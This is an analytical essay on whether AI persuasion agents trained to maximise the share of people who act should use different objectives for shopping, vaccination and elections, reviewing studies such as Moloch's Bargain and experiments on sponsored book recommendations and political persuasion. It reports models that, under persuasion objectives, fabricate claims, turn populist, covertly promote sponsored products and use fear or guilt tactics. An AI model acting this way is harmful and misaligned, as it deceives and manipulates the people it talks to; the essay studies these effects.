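# Should an AI system's objective change when it influences votes, health or purchases?

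## What it means to use one objective for votes, health and shopping

Developers can train an AI system to influence what people do, for example by writing advertisements, answering parents' questions about a vaccine or arguing with voters in a chat window. In each case, the developer trains the system to increase some measure of success, which is called its objective. An objective is domain-agnostic if the developer applies it in the same way whatever the subject of the influence. An obvious candidate is the share of people who take the action the client wants, since anyone can count it for a shop, a clinic or a campaign. The question is whether using the same objective for every subject is in itself a fault and, if so, for which subjects a developer should choose another objective or turn the work down.

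Developers often cannot measure what people want from a system, so they use a proxy, something they can measure, as its objective. Engineers at Meta, for example, trained a language model to write Facebook advertisements and rewarded it for clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* that the true goal is purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

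Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what it should do, though researchers define "should" differently. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, gives the working definition behind much current research: "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". It also separates specification, which defines the behaviour a developer wants, from validation, which checks that this behaviour serves the user, the developer or society. A system can meet its specification and fail validation. For instance, a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to pander to each user's opinions. The kind of misalignment that matters for persuasion is a gap between what a system pursues and what it ought to pursue. This is broader than a failure to behave "as intended", because a client can intend something that nobody ought to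 pursue.

A domain is an area of life with its own purposes and norms. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on this idea. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, summarise her account of society as a set of distinct spheres, each with its own roles (such as doctor or teacher), activities, norms and guiding values. Health, consumer trade and politics, or more precisely the civic domain, are three such spheres. The civic domain covers elections, voting, public policy and the discussion by which citizens decide them.

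*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that AI practitioners who abstract from the domain of application also lose touch with its norms. The habit goes well beyond advertising. In *Scopes of Alignment* (2025), Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM observe that the leading developers aim at a single set of values for all contexts and deployments. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with norms that suit its social role.

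### One agent, three clients

Suppose that three clients hire the same persuasion agent, a language model that converses with people online. A cosmetics firm wants to sell a shampoo, a health department wants more parents to vaccinate their children, and a candidate for parliament wants votes. The developer trains the agent on one reward for all three. The agent talks to n people; write aᵢ = 1 if person i takes the desired action and aᵢ = 0 if not. The reward is then

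R = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

If 70 people out of 1,000 act, the reward R is 0.07, whether they bought a bottle, booked an injection or cast a vote. The formula for R has no term for the domain. The client's brief specifies which action counts, and R is the fraction of people who take it.

The agent can still talk differently on different jobs. People respond to different things when they choose a shampoo and when they choose a government, and training will pick up the difference because it affects how many of them act. But the test of success stays the same, so a lie about the rival candidate and a true statement about the vaccine earn the same reward if they get the same share of people to act. The sum leaves out whatever happens to those people afterwards, or to anyone outside the n.

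Meta's advertising model comes close to this design. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model, a second model that scores text, to predict which had drawn more clicks per view. They then trained the writing model to maximise that score, minus penalties for length and for drifting too far from its starting point. The training formula has no term for an advertisement's subject, which can affect the result only through the clicks it is likely to draw. The engineers did have some information about the domain, because they adjusted for each advertiser's line of business when they analysed the test. In that test, which ran for ten weeks with about 35,000 American advertisers, the click rate was roughly 3.3%, compared with roughly 3.1% for a model that only imitated good advertisements. Jiang and colleagues also propose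 the method for public awareness campaigns, with vaccination as one example.

For the health client, there is a randomised trial from China, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Parents in 90 school classes got a chatbot, while parents in another 90 got only the usual local promotion of vaccination against HPV, the virus behind almost all cervical cancers. After two weeks, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated a daughter or booked an appointment, against 1.8% of the others. Each of those percentages is an R. The gap of 5.3 points is a better measure of the chatbot's contribution, because some parents would have booked anyway and a developer who rewards the raw share credits the agent with them too. Much more depends on the share in the running example, where it is something to maximise, than in the study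 by Hou and colleagues, who used it to judge a trial.

The evidence on politics covers petition signing and political views, not votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about one of eight real petitions, for about seven minutes on average. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the participants were paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. Separate experiments summarised by Nature Asia (2025) suggest that AI models can sway voters' political views, though the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over humans in changing attitudes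 extends to raising real donations to charity, where the comparison was with human canvassers.

These are all separate systems. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to a single agent for several fields. It used one procedure to train language models for sales, elections and social media. Only the "anchor", the text the model had to work from, changed between tasks. It was a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. The training audiences were simulated and there was no health task, but the design shows how little a developer has to change to move from selling products to promoting candidates.

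### Three claims in one accusation

Someone who calls uniform optimisation misaligned may be making any of three claims. A reader can accept one without accepting the others, and each needs a different kind of support.

The proxy claim is that R fails to measure what is wanted in some domains. Whether it does depends largely on whose wants are considered. The shampoo firm wants little more than a sale. The health department wants children protected and uses bookings as a proxy, but a booking can count as a success without a child having been vaccinated. Of the 92 parents whom Hou and colleagues counted as successes in the chatbot group, 75 had an appointment and only 17 had a vaccinated daughter. The candidate wants votes, which R measures, so R matches the client's goal. It falls short only on the view that political persuasion should leave voters with a better understanding of the choice.

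To support the proxy claim, a researcher has to measure that other quantity separately and show that it diverges from R as R rises. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for politics. They found almost no correlation between how far a method shifted opinions and how many signatures it won (r = 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of every technique. Rewarding an agent for signatures would therefore steer it away from informing people, even though information alone also wins signatures.

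Accuracy can decline too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's belief. The persuading model drafted at least twelve replies per turn and sent the one with the highest score. Across their experiments on 707 political issues, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results establish a gap in politics, but not whether it is wider there than in shopping. The case for separate objectives depends on that comparison, because if R fails equally everywhere, the remedy is one better objective for every domain.

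The claim about harm to others is that the client's success harms people besides the client. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. They give the example of a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed. If he sees it and carries on, the same software is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. A candidate who is content to win by falsehood is an example of this second failure, so the voters won't be helped by a proxy that better captures what the candidate wants.

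Supporting this claim requires showing who gains, who loses and how much in each domain. El and Zou argue that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organisations behind the systems may be held responsible only where the law finds them liable. Third parties can also benefit, since a vaccine against a contagious disease protects people who never spoke to the agent. Counting the losses requires first judging which harms are wrongs, because society accepts some losses as competition, such as a rival shampoo maker's lost sales or a rival candidate's lost votes, and these do not count against the system. Korinek and Balwit make this point about firms, which norms permit to take customers from one another as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law.

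The remaining claim is that some goods should not be pursued in this way at all. Suppose the candidate's agent tells no lies, every voter it talks to ends up well informed, and no bystander is worse off. If it is still wrong for a machine to tune its sentences to raise a vote share, neither of the other claims explains why. Philosophers have made a parallel argument about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on markets cites Michael Walzer's view that market morality belongs in the market and that society should block market exchanges in other spheres.

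No experiment can establish a claim of this sort. Its defenders have to argue what a vote is for and why optimised persuasion would spoil it, and explain why canvassers and campaign posters, which also aim at votes, do not spoil it already. They would also find it hard to express the claim as a very large harm. Korinek and Balwit concede that the usual formulas for social welfare may miss deontological considerations, meaning duties and rights that hold whatever the total benefit, and that it is hard to say how much weight these should get if they are included.

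The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls disagreement over how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, and points to voting as one procedure that people accept for settling it. Unlike the shampoo agent, the candidate's agent tries to influence the procedure by which a society might decide what such agents may do.

### Four possible answers

A developer who has heard the three claims can respond in four ways. The table applies each to the candidate's brief.

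| Answer | What the developer does | What the agent then does for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective | Trains on R in every domain | Maximises the share of people who vote for the candidate |
| Same objective under constraints | Keeps R and adds limits that the agent must respect | Maximises the same share, but makes no false statements |
| Distinct objective | Replaces R with another quantity in this domain | Maximises, say, the share of voters who can describe both candidates' positions correctly |
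| Prohibition | Rules out this kind of task | Declines the brief |

Constraints leave the pressure of R in place. The agent will still find whatever raises the vote share within the limits, so the limits must cover every tactic that matters. Meta's engineers used a mild version of this approach when they saw that the reward alone produced advertisements that were too long and added a length penalty. A distinct objective removes the pressure but risks losing the client, since the candidate was paying for votes. Prohibition fits the claim about kind less well than it seems to. The philosopher Debra Satz warns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that banning a problematic market can lead to black markets and evasion, and a campaign turned down by one supplier may simply go to a less scrupulous one.

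Anyone setting or judging such an objective can take the decisions in the order in which they depend on one another. The first step is to establish the effects of R in each domain, because the claims about proxies and harm both rest on them. The next is to consider the philosophical question of whether a domain differs in kind, then score the domains by how vulnerable the people in them are and how much damage could follow, and then examine the best case for keeping one standard everywhere. It makes sense to choose between a limit, a new objective and a ban, and to write down the new objective, only after these steps. The new objective will also need a way to recognise which domain a conversation belongs to, and a check that the change has worked. The whole procedure can be tested against Facebook's experience of treating civic and health posts separately, and against the rules that governments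 and AI companies now apply.

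## Measure what the single objective does in each domain

The most direct way to measure the effects of R would be to train one agent on it for shoppers, patients and voters, and compare what it tells each group. *Moloch's Bargain*, which El and Zou first posted in October 2025, is the closest published experiment, though it covers social media instead of health. The abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reported a trade-off for each task. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The figures for harm are relative changes, and several start from very small numbers.

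### How El and Zou trained and tested the models

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. The model had to turn an Amazon description of an electronics product into a sales pitch, a biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a campaign speech, or a CNN or Daily Mail news article into a social media post that would get as many likes as possible. In all three tasks, El and Zou instructed it to stay faithful to the source text, called the anchor. They drew 1,024 anchors for training and another 1,024 for testing in each task.

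GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience using 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each persona, it compared two messages about the same anchor, wrote its thoughts and chose one message.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most personas preferred, discards the other, and makes the model more likely to write messages like the winner. Let a be the anchor, m* the winning message, and π(m* | a) the probability that the model writes m* when given a. Training then minimises the average over all anchors of

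L₁ = −log π(m* | a)

The other method, text feedback, adds a second task. The model must also predict the thoughts t₁ to t₂₀ that the personas wrote about the two messages m₁ and m₂:

L₂ = L₁ − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Unlike a bare choice, the thoughts can show which parts of a message worked. Like R, both formulas lack terms for accuracy and domain, so a message's truth matters only as far as it affects the personas' choices.

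El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version and counted how often the personas preferred the trained model's message. A tie would be 50%, so the "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated shoppers picked the trained model's pitch about 56.3% of the time. Both pitches were for the same product, and the figure does not measure revenue.

To check for harm, the researchers had the larger model GPT-4o read each message beside its anchor and answer a yes-or-no question, called a probe. The sales probe checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading. The disinformation probe, used for both elections and social media, checks whether a message introduces any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. Campaign speeches are also checked for charged populist phrases such as "take back", and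 social media posts for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

Some of the claims the probes flagged were plainly false. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80. But the disinformation probe would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false accusation that contained no numbers. The populism probe has a similar weakness, because a speech can take combative language from the candidate's own biography. El and Zou checked 20 messages per probe by hand. The human labels agreed with the probe on 18 of the 20 messages for four probes and on 16 for the unsafe encouragement probe. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but 20 messages are too few to estimate the error rate for behaviour that appears in one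 or two messages in a hundred.

### How large the increases are

The table gives the percentage of messages that each probe flagged before and after training. The last column gives the approximate change, in percentage points, needed to exceed sampling error.

| Probe | Model | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 0.9 |
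| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 1.3 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 2.1 |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 2.0 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 3.9 |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | 3.7 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 1.5 |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 2.2 |
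| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 1.1 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 0.9 |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages, or about three more in every 1,024. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation was from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more. The 188.6% rise on social media was from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about 32 more.

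The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. In sales, the 6.3-point gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation that the abstract reports comes from Llama after text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. In elections, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama after text feedback, but both harm figures come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The Llama run that gained 4.9 points had 26.2% more disinformation, which is higher than the abstract's figure, and 8.5% more populism, which is lower. All three social media figures come from one run, Qwen after text feedback.

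The link between gains and harms varies across models. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods while its engagement rose. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales (0.1 and 0.5 points), yet its misrepresentation rose by more than a third in relative terms, which looks more like noise in a handful of messages than a side effect of selling more. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is based on at most three versions of one model.

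### Which increases exceed sampling error

Almost all the single-run probe rates are multiples of 1/1,024. For example, 0.98% is ten messages and 1.27% is thirteen. So the probe read about one message per test anchor. El and Zou ran each probe three times and published the standard deviation across runs. If the three runs reread the same messages, as their description suggests, the standard deviation measures how consistent GPT-4o is, not how much the rates would change with a different set of messages.

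For two groups of n messages, the standard error of the difference between their rates is roughly

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the average of the two rates. If training had no effect, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors would still turn up in about one comparison in twenty. For Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, p is 0.0244 and n is 1,024, so the standard error is 0.68 points and the change would have to exceed 1.3 points. The observed change is 0.32.

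By this test, only two of the 20 comparisons in the table show an increase beyond sampling error. Both concern Qwen's disinformation on social media, and none concern sales or elections. Llama's fall in disinformation after text feedback also just exceeds sampling error. The test is somewhat conservative because both versions of a model wrote about the same anchors, and comparing them anchor by anchor might detect smaller changes. Also, 18 of the 20 comparisons show some increase, which is harder to attribute to chance than any single increase, even though pairs of comparisons share a baseline.

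In a second set of runs, El and Zou repeated the training with an audience of demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and town or country) instead of personas, and this time the rates rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, election disinformation changed by 0.0%, unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0%. The rates are noisy, however. An untrained model has not learned from any audience, so its rate should be about the same in both sets, but the untrained Llama had 7.78% disinformation on social media in one and 5.86% in the other. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest change from training Llama on this probe.

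Pooling the two sets gives steadier estimates. Qwen's populism rises from about 25% before training to just under 30% after it, and its disinformation on social media rises from about 2% to 4%. Both increases are well beyond sampling error. Llama's populism rises from about 22% to 24%, which is barely beyond sampling error. The changes in sales misrepresentation and election disinformation are still within sampling error, although misrepresentation rose in all eight sales runs.

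Populism is therefore the study's best evidence that R does something bad in elections, but people can dispute whether it is a harm. El and Zou grant that populism can express genuine public sentiment. They count it as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and sets groups against each other. A reader who regards "fight for the people" as ordinary campaigning will count it as a change of style. El and Zou did not run a comparable test for exaggerated or inflammatory language in sales pitches, so the study cannot establish whether R does more harm in elections than in sales.

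El and Zou also tested one of their models, Llama, on 38 people, who compared product descriptions it wrote before and after training with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. El and Zou did not run a similar test for campaign speeches. Simulated voters also cannot look anything up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications that the personas did not.

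### Persuading real people about politics

General-purpose chatbots have campaigned when asked. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants in which chatbots running on four models argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. They carried out the assigned task in every conversation. The median conversation had 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant.

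The best evidence on what happens when someone trains a system to persuade comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 707 political issues and involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. The team checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of them more accurate than not.

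Their reward model selected the reply most likely to shift a person's belief. It is similar to R, but it targets opinions instead of actions. When the team applied it to open models with only basic conversational training, persuasion rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2. Training the same models to imitate 9,270 persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and barely changed persuasion. So the loss of accuracy came with selecting replies for their effect on the listener, and exposure to persuasive examples did not cause it.

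Prompting produced larger losses in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to persuade people with facts and evidence, which was the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tested. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024 and 12.5 points less accurate. OpenAI does not publish what it changed between the two, so the cause is unknown. The team estimated that a system combining every persuasive feature they tested would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across their conditions was under six claims, with 16% inaccurate.

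If false claims persuade better than true ones, an honesty rule loses the client votes. If false claims are only a by-product of making many claims, the rule loses far fewer votes, provided that the agent can find enough true things to say. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. This is a weak test because the increase was so small. But they also found that, for a given total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones was not associated with more persuasion.

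*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared AI models with people including 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI models shifted political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 more than the canvassers. Their advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. An average AI reply had 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

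Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This makes it less likely that R alone will penalize lying, because that depends on people noticing lies and leaving.

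In the same study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI did this by giving concrete information about what a donation achieves.

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support a petition, but won signatures mainly from people who already did. Across the conditions of the first experiment, how much participants said they had learned was closely related to attitude change (r = 0.87) but unrelated to signing (r = −0.15). An agent trained on R, which counts actions, would therefore be rewarded more for mobilising sympathisers, while one trained on opinion change would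 focus on people who were not yet convinced. Both would look successful on their own measure, but their effects on a political debate would be quite different.

Persuasion also wears off. In the experiments on 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This matters more for a candidate than for a shop, which has its money as soon as the customer buys. A voter persuaded in spring may have returned to their earlier view by autumn, so a campaign has reason to deploy the agent late in the race or repeatedly.

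### Sponsored advice about books

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions, but a good experiment on shopping appeared in April 2026. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

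With the search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, the share was 26.8%, not significantly different from the search page. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. All five models had similar effects. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from changing the chatbot's objective, and little came from the chat format.

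In another group, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products as sponsored. Even so, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop from the 61.2% who did so without the warning or labels. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share choosing a promoted product fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly.

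A rule that forbids only false statements would have allowed most of what the chatbots did to promote sponsored books. Outright fabrication was rare, only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others. The models praised sponsored books lavishly and tailored the pitch to the reader. They also described unsponsored books flatly and added caveats, and these two tactics had the strongest association with success. That association may not be causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation.

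It is less clear whether the readers were harmed. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, which they take as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. When participants then learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot, and hardly at all in the search group. So the persuaded readers valued their books neither more nor less than other readers did, at least until they learned about the sponsorship. This result is useful for the proxy claim because it comes from outside politics and shows R, the sponsor's measure of success, nearly tripling while a separate measure of what the buyer got out of the exchange stayed flat.

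The stakes were low, with one book from one short session. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random. A real advertiser could match products to readers, which might make the persuasion stronger and the recommendations better.

### Health, and one comparison across domains

The evidence on health is thinner and more favourable. Hou and colleagues tested a vaccine chatbot that moved more parents towards an action that protects their child. Nobody trained the chatbot to maximise bookings, so the trial cannot show what it would have told hesitant parents if it had been trained that way. The petition study lists vaccination among the more consequential behaviours that still need testing.

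Results from separate studies in different domains are hard to compare because the studies measure persuasion differently. A 5-point rise in appointments, for example, is a different kind of result from a 5-point shift on an opinion scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers politics and health among other subjects, found that researchers had measured persuasion as attitude change, intention, compliance, support for a policy or how convincing a message seemed.

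In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided part of this problem by using one model and one general design in three domains. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. A third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they gave it the goal without these tactics and told it not to deceive or invent information.

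The results differed by domain:

| Domain | Effect of the AI on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition; no clear effect on donations |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs, and the manipulative one strengthened the most | More people invested their bonus; no clear effect on requests for professional advice |
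| Health | The manipulative version reversed more beliefs; the other version strengthened fewer than the cards did | No clear effect |

People appeared hardest to influence on health, but the health task was a choice between invented supplements with different side effects, which is closer to shopping than to vaccination. The actions also differed, since signing a petition was free and trying a supplement meant giving up part of a bonus. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test manipulation in the domain where people will use a system. Their results support that advice better than they support any ranking of domains. Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

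In public policy, the version of the model told to manipulate did no better than the version told not to deceive. In finance it did better on one measure of belief, and in health only the manipulative version changed people's minds. In this experiment, an honesty rule would therefore have taken little influence away from a client with a political message, but more from a seller of supplements. Even when told not to deceive, the model used a manipulative tactic in 8.8% of its replies about policy, compared with 30.3% when told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues did not count the tactics in finance or health because they had validated their detection method only on policy.

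### What the measurements support

The evidence that optimised persuasion damages accuracy is strongest for politics, where researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of claims. Nobody has checked claims on that scale in a shop or a clinic. The bookshop experiment shows that a persuasive objective distorts advice in a shop too, without much lying. El and Zou's sales figures point in the same direction but are too small to support a conclusion on their own. A developer who changed the objective for elections but left the sales agent on R would be relying on a difference between the two domains that no experiment has established.

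Honesty limits have better support in every domain. Listeners in the political experiments could not tell true claims from false ones, and there is no reason to expect shoppers to do better, so accuracy depends on whoever builds the system. Clients may also lose little under these limits if the agent can replace false claims with true ones, because the two were about equally persuasive in those experiments. Clients would lose more if the rule left the agent with fewer claims to make, because persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between a model told not to deceive and one told to manipulate. Clients who sell investments or supplements may lose more, but a client who depends on deception for sales has a weak claim to that income.

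Telling a model in its prompt to be accurate is not enough while the reward ignores accuracy. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source, and the models still made things up both before and after training. A ban on false statements is also too narrow if the agent can succeed by describing the alternatives carelessly. A developer could require the agent to describe every option with equal care, and check this by comparing the length of the descriptions and the number of caveats. In the bookshop experiment, the descriptions were nearly equal in length when the chatbot had no reason to persuade, but differed widely in both length and caveats when it did.

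The case for a separate civic objective draws on two findings that honesty limits would not address. Training made campaign speeches more populist, and the conversations that taught people most were no better at winning signatures. Both findings give reason to doubt that R serves voters, but there is similar reason to doubt that it serves the bookshop's buyers, who got no more out of their books when the sponsor's success tripled. Showing that the civic domain is worse would require training one model on R for all three clients, with real people, the same probes for false and one-sided claims, and a separate measure of what each audience gained. At the rates El and Zou found, 1,024 messages per domain would be far too few.

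## Ask whether the domain is different in kind

The experiments don't settle whether R does more damage in elections than in shops. Some philosophers would say that a developer need not wait for the answer, because they think it is wrong to treat certain goods as commodities, to be bought and sold like any other, even if everyone involved ends up better off. If a vote is such a good, elections may need a different objective even if R harms voters no more than shoppers. But these theories are about buying and selling, and an agent that argues with voters doesn't pay them. The argument therefore also has to show that what is wrong with buying votes is wrong with influencing them by argument, which is the hardest part.

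### Spheres and blocked exchanges

The political theorist Michael Walzer presents the best-known theory of this kind in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He starts from "social meanings", a society's shared understandings of what each good is for. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, summarized Walzer's idea that conventions assign different goods to different spheres, each with its own principle of fairness. For instance, medical care should go to the people who need it, while shampoo can go to whoever pays.

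Walzer is less troubled by inequality within a sphere than by dominance. A good is dominant when the people who hold it can use it to get goods from other spheres, where it should not count. If one citizen beats another in an election, the two become unequal in politics. The inequality stays in politics as long as the office does not also bring the winner better medical care, better schools or business opportunities. A society that keeps its inequalities separate in this way has what Walzer calls complex equality. He contrasts this with simple equality, in which everyone has the same amount of money. Free exchange would soon undo simple equality.

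Money is the good most likely to become dominant. In the book's chapter *Money and commodities*, Walzer borrows Marx's description of money as the "universal pander", which can bring anyone together with anything. Societies resist by blocking exchanges, and Walzer lists fourteen goods or practices that money should not buy. A reader's summary of the chapter, *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), lists seven of them: human beings; political power and influence; criminal justice; the freedoms of speech, press, religion and assembly; the right to marry and have children; the right to leave the community; and exemptions from duties such as military service. The rest include political office, prizes, divine grace, and love and friendship. Votes come under political power, so citizens may not sell them, just as officials may not sell their decisions.

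Demichelis (2022), in *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil*, applies Walzer to AI and argues that machine learning breaks down the borders between spheres because it uses any correlation that improves a prediction, even one between playing video games and creditworthiness. Tamar Sharon has used the same framework to criticise technology companies that move into medicine. Demichelis is concerned with how systems judge people, whereas R determines how a system tries to influence them, but R also takes no account of the borders between spheres.

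### Different ways of valuing

Walzer's case rests on what a society thinks about its goods, while the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks at how people value them. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They love a child, respect a fellow citizen, appreciate a painting and use a bottle of shampoo. Use is the right attitude to a commodity but not to a child or a citizen.

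Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, discusses Anderson's argument against paid surrogate motherhood. Anderson thinks the proper purpose of pregnancy is an emotional bond with the child, but the contract obliges the woman to suppress any love she comes to feel for it, and a higher fee would not answer that objection.

Anderson also contrasts politics with markets. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, explains the contrast using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". Customers who dislike a shampoo can exit by buying another brand, while citizens who dislike a law are supposed to use voice, by complaining, arguing and trying to persuade others.

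Other philosophers doubt that selling a good has much to do with how people value it. Debra Satz objects in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that a person can regard food as a basic need and still accept the sale of spaghetti, and Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski hold that people may sell whatever they may give away. Satz's objection works well against the idea that a price in itself degrades a good, but less well against the same worry about an objective. Buyers can do what they like with spaghetti, so its price does not determine how they value it, whereas R determines which of an agent's sentences training will reward.

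Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, separates two often confused objections to selling goods such as kidneys. The first, which he calls coercion in these lectures, is that the sale is unfair because a peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has not really chosen freely. The second, corruption, is that the sale degrades the good itself. In a society without poverty or desperate need, the fairness objection would disappear. The corruption objection would remain, because if selling organs is degrading, it is degrading for rich and poor alike.

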